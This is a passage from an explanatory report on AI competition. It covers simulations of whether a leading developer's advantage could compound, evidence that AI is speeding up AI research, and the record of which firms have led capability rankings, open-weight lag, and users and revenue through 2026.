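One of Sytsma's examples sets λx and λh at −0.15, β at 0.2 and μ at 0.05. The left side is then 0.010 and the right side is 0.015, so the gap eventually closes. A modest increase in μ, which is how much an economy reinvests, to 0.07 changes the two sides to 0.014 and 0.012, and the leader pulls away.

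Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment in capital responded either quickly or slowly. The table shows the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital | Lead tends to close | Lead tends to grow, but income gap is below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
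|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme results more common but had little effect on how often the lead tended to close. In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's. To reach a 100-fold gap, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years.

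These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Roughly 78 percent of the simulations with a positive λx therefore reached that gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The results depend mainly on whether λx is positive, meaning that better AI makes a technology gap widen by itself.

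The upper limit of 0.50 is questionable too. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter to the economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the advantage. He calculates from this that the gap would widen by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies that number by the size of the gap, so this adds 1 a year to a gap of 2. The follower therefore falls behind faster and faster, which the original calculation doesn't imply.

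Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest policy restricted the leader's access to hardware and slowed its research. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases where λx was negative, but in only 12 percent of the cases where λx was positive.

Sytsma also simplifies by assuming that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a shortage of workers never holds the leader back. He shows that the leader could still pull away if AI were an imperfect substitute, though probably at a different speed. He also assumes that AI does what its owners want, and that imitation doesn't get stronger as the gap grows. If imitation did get stronger, some leads that grow forever in the model would settle at a large but finite size. The model describes whole economies, so it doesn't show whether one company could pull away from another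 in the same country.

### Does AI already speed up AI research?

Developers report that their staff use AI much more than they did a year ago. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, describes how the company's engineers moved from using chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that can write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. The amount of code per person has risen eightfold.

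Those are Anthropic's figures about its own product. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, because researchers also have to choose what to try, wait for experiments and work out what the results mean. AI may also make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

OpenAI has published a measure of how much its researchers use coding agents. According to Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily use cost almost nothing in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump after late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The measure doesn't show what researchers gained from using the agents.

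METR, an independent organization that measures AI capabilities, tested whether AI agents could produce improvements themselves. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, costing around $2,500, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

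METR then gave six AI models the highly optimized code from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents had so far made only small contributions. The test was hard because contestants had already found the easy improvements, and it covers only one small part of AI research.

People often say that AI agents pick only the low-hanging fruit in research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps improve an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot picks only apples that people could easily reach, the number it picks exaggerates how much it helps. But it may still save people time that they can spend on the higher branches.

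### Is the feedback strong enough?

Even if AI speeds up research, progress may not keep accelerating, because the remaining discoveries may get harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback has to be to sustain the acceleration. It looks at algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can reach the same capability with less computing power.

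In their basic model, efficiency affects further progress in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder. More efficient algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with research. The economists add the two effects:

total feedback = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research)

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. If the total is above 1, progress speeds up even without more researchers or computers. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls unless developers keep adding researchers or computers.

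Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, the effect of efficiency on capability is 0.6 and the effect of capability on research is 0.5. The total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress would slow. If AI became twice as useful for research, the effect of capability on research would rise to 1 and the total to 1.1, so progress would speed up. The feedback could weaken again if researchers ran short of data or of computers for experiments.

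To compare this with real AI, the economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with the factor of about 4 needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

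Tom Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, although it seems to be getting stronger. In a note published by METR (2026), where both work, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data on how much AI contributes to research would have to come from AI developers.

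The same threshold helps show when a lead would grow. Suppose two developers work separately with equal staff and computers, and one starts a year ahead. The follower makes the same progress a year later, so it stays a year behind however strong the feedback is. But the strength of the feedback affects how much progress the leader makes in that year.

If the total feedback is exactly 1 and AI doubles in efficiency every year, a leader who is one year ahead always has AI twice as efficient as the follower's. If the feedback is weaker, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the leader's advantage shrinks towards nothing. If it is stronger, the doublings might take 12 months, then 6, then 3. After 21 months the leader's AI would be eight times as efficient as when it started, while the follower, nine months in, would not yet have completed its first doubling.

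A positive λx in Sytsma's model means roughly the same thing, except that the feedback must also be strong enough to outpace imitation. If the estimate of 9 percent is right, AI developers are not yet in the situation that produced nearly all of his 100-fold gaps. A leader could still pull ahead by having more money or computers, which the comparison of two equal developers leaves out.

When an AI developer sells access to its best model, other companies' engineers may become more productive too. The leader gains most from a model while only its own staff can use it. If Willison's guess about GPT-6 Astra is right, OpenAI's researchers had that advantage for about six weeks at most before the model's release.

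Sharing could even cause an acceleration that no developer could sustain alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organizations that use one another's improvements. It finds that feedback can sustain itself across the whole field even when it is too weak to do so within any one organization. AI would then improve faster and faster, but a developer that stopped sharing might lose the feedback that was speeding up its own progress.

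## How long have leads among AI developers lasted so far?

Since early 2024, the top model in one widely used ranking of AI systems has usually stayed there for less than two months. Even so, OpenAI has had the top model for most of that period.

The ranking is the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score from many tests described in the last section. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs it, estimates each test's difficulty by comparing models that have taken several of the same tests, and good results on harder tests count for more. Epoch set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a person.

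### Who has had the best model

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but in Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, eight of the 17 new leaders were OpenAI models that replaced other OpenAI models. The table counts leads by firm instead, and continues to 9 November 2026.

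| Firm with the top model | Took the lead | Days in front |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | 67 |

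Counted this way, the median lead after GPT-4's lasted about 11 weeks, and OpenAI's three longest lasted six or seven months. OpenAI had the top model for about three-quarters of the time between February 2024 and November 2026.

That share partly reflects how often OpenAI releases models. A firm that releases an improved model every two months will set more records than an equally good firm that releases one every six. In addition, five of the 12 OpenAI models that took the lead between GPT-4's release and June 2026 were "pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer. Their scores depend on how much computing OpenAI was willing to sell per answer as well as on what it had discovered.

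Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, so some of the changes are too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by scoring 126.5 to GPT-4's 126.2, although the margin of error was several points. If GPT-4 had scored half a point more, OpenAI's first lead would have lasted 15 months instead of 12, because OpenAI's next model scored higher than Claude 3 Opus.

Scores also change when Epoch adds tests and recalculates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in an earlier edition but 0.8 points behind in the September edition. On the earlier scores, Anthropic would not have taken the lead in June 2026.

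*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a statistical method for estimating how likely one model is to be more capable than another, which Epoch adopted in November 2026. The method gives GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model that autumn, a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

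The latest change was larger. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The top score has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point gap equals around four months of progress. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Fable 5.2 on a separate index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

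On that index, Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its highest setting and GPT-6.2 Astra about 62. At a lower setting the two models tie, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The two indexes also had different leaders before Fable 5.2 came out, with GPT-6 Astra first on Epoch's and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on Artificial Analysis's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

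Two firms can also lead in different fields at the same time. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra took first place overall in September, it set a record in mathematics but was still 3 points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Even the best model may not be good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

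### How quickly rivals copied reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This was a large advance, as the better of the two scored almost 7 points more than the previous leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows what followed, using scores from Epoch's September 2026 data.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
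|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | January 2025 | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 144.6 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek offered a preview of its model in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek passed o1-preview a little more than four months after o1-preview's release, and Google did so the next day. By then OpenAI had released the full o1. Anthropic came within a point of o1 ten weeks after its release, and Google passed it after 14 weeks.

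OpenAI had published little about how it built o1. It said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward. It also showed that o1's results kept improving with more training and more time to think. But it hid most of the model's reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Rivals therefore knew the approach worked and roughly what it involved, but not the details.

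They could find many of the details in older research. DeepSeek trained R1 with a form of reinforcement learning that it had described in a February 2024 paper on mathematics, seven months before o1-preview. Its R1 paper also describes two other approaches that it tried without success, which suggests that it was working out the method for itself. Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced a similarly trained reasoning model at almost the same time as R1, so neither company can have relied on the other's paper.

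OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek had help beyond publications and the knowledge that reasoning models worked. But o1's answers would have revealed only part of how it was trained, because they left out most of its reasoning.

For the first followers, knowing that a model like o1 could be built probably mattered more than anything OpenAI published. Some of them may have started similar work before o1 came out, so it's hard to be more precise. Publication probably mattered more after January 2025, when DeepSeek explained how it had trained R1 and let anyone download the model. Later developers could then start from a method that worked.

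### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Most of the leading models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones shows how long an advance remains available only from a few companies.

Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and counted the days back to the last date on which the leading closed model wasn't clearly better.

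This rule favors open-weight models because it counts them as matching closed models unless the difference is statistically significant. The estimate rises to six months if an open-weight model must score higher than the closed model to count as having caught up. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

Epoch's scores also show how long rivals took to beat three of OpenAI's most important models.

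| OpenAI model | Released | Until any rival scored higher | Until an open-weight model scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 12 months | 16 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 3 months | 7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 months | 8 months |

GPT-4 stands out in both columns. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* likewise finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match its abilities. GPT-4 may have been exceptional, or its rivals may have started further behind, since some of them were still raising money and building large computers in 2023.

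The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months in tests of hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which summarizes results from autumn 2026. They trail by about seven months in a test of reading furniture assembly instructions. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched the score of a closed model only 3.4 months older on Artificial Analysis's general index. But the best closed model at the time scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

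Public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. These models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones.

### Models that nobody outside can test

These comparisons include only models with enough public test results, and developers sometimes keep their best systems to themselves. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. Google's first lead on the index, which lasted 22 days, came between those two dates, so OpenAI may have had a better model that the public couldn't use yet.

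OpenAI has since restricted its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. Outsiders could judge some of the mathematics but couldn't run the usual tests on the model. The rankings therefore don't show whether a developer has a private model that is far ahead or is already selling its best one.

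A leader's position in the rankings may also be weaker than it looks if a rival has an unreleased model that is nearly as good. When developers hold models back for safety testing, the order of release is an even less reliable guide to who made the advance first.

### Who has the users and the revenue?

ChatGPT has been the most widely used AI assistant since soon after its launch in November 2022. In October 2025 OpenAI said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Google said its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once or twice a month, so the gap was wider than the difference between those two numbers. By November 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users.

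However, ChatGPT's market lead is shrinking, and its share of the assistant market fell below half. In the Pew survey described earlier, it led Gemini by 20 percentage points among US adults, a much smaller lead than Google's in search.

Leads in users have lasted longer than leads in quality. Between March 2023 and November 2026, first place on Epoch's index passed from one firm to another 11 times, while ChatGPT always had the most users. This resembles web search, but it's a weaker test of users' loyalty because OpenAI was seldom far behind. Its longest period without the top model was about 12 weeks, so few users had much reason to leave. Nobody knows whether they would stay if ChatGPT were clearly worse for several years.

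ChatGPT also had less help from defaults than Google did. People had to open its app or website, while Google could put Gemini in front of people who already used its search engine and Android phones. Habit and a familiar name may explain more of ChatGPT's lead than defaults do. But four years is not long, since AltaVista had been running for five when Google overtook it.

Revenue tells a different story. The table gives annualized revenue, which usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by 12.

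| Company | Date | Annualized revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | The company |
| Anthropic | Early 2025 | About $1 billion | The company |
| OpenAI | 2025 | More than $20 billion | The company |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | More than $65 billion | One unnamed source |
| OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | More than $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | Late September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |

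OpenAI's finance chief gave the company's first two revenue figures, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. Anthropic published its early figure when it raised money in September 2025. The 2026 figures, which are less certain, come from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, and Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*.

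The figure for Anthropic fits with a later one in Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #190*, which puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. OpenAI's two figures are harder to reconcile, because its revenue would have had to grow by well over half in about six weeks. They may measure different things, or one may be wrong.

If the figures are roughly right, Anthropic earned about a sixth as much as OpenAI at the start of 2025 and more than OpenAI by the summer of 2026. It did this with far fewer users than ChatGPT. Its growth came largely from coding and from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Businesses pay for these by usage, so an AI developer can earn a lot from relatively few customers.

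Business customers may also be easier to lose than consumers, because a software company can send some of its work to a rival's model and compare the results, which most people with a chatbot on their phones will never do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the newest open-weight models can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. They say this wasn't true of DeepSeek-R1, which attracted enormous attention but did hardly any work of economic value.

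The price of a leading model's level of quality also falls quickly. GPT-6 Astra was at the top of Epoch AI's index in September 2026. About 11 weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score on Artificial Analysis's index at about 15 percent of the cost per task. In 2025, Epoch found that open-weight models able to run on an ordinary gaming computer were a year or less behind the frontier. A developer that stopped improving its model would therefore soon be competing with models that cost almost nothing to use.

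Investors have continued to back OpenAI even though other developers' models often overtake its own. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors may care more about its users and future revenue than about who has the best model in a given month.

### Two readings of the record

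The record could mean that knowledge spreads quickly among leading developers. Rivals matched OpenAI's reasoning models in about four months, although the company had kept most of the method secret. They took a year to pass GPT-4 but only three months to pass GPT-5. If rivals keep catching up this quickly, a developer would have to make one large advance after another to stay ahead.

But only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have ever led the index, so the leading group could be extending its lead over everyone else even as its members overtake one another. Epoch's earlier estimate put open-weight models three months and about 7 points behind between 2023 and October 2025, compared with four months and 8 points in early 2026. That increase is within the margin of error. The gap when a new open-weight model was released grew more clearly, from 3 points for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 10 for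 GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

A month later, however, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was only 5 points behind the leader. An estimate of how fast the gap is growing can therefore depend heavily on the last month it includes.

Some rich American companies have fallen back too. When Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it was less than a point behind the best model. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 was about 6 points behind and Meta's latest model about 7. Both scored lower than Kimi K3, so money and access to chips haven't been enough to keep a company in the leading group.

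A shortage of chips may still limit companies outside the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. If the next advances need much more computing power than reasoning models did, knowing how to make them will help Chinese developers less.

The two readings can both be right because, as Kokotajlo argued, a lead of the same length matters more when progress is faster. A company four months behind trails by 2 points if models improve by 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning, and by almost 5 points if they improve by 14 points a year. A follower could stay the same number of months behind even as its models fall further behind in what they can do.

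Developers outside the leading group can catch up. In August 2026, Google's newest model was about 5 points behind the leader on Epoch's index. By early November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was in first place on Artificial Analysis's index.
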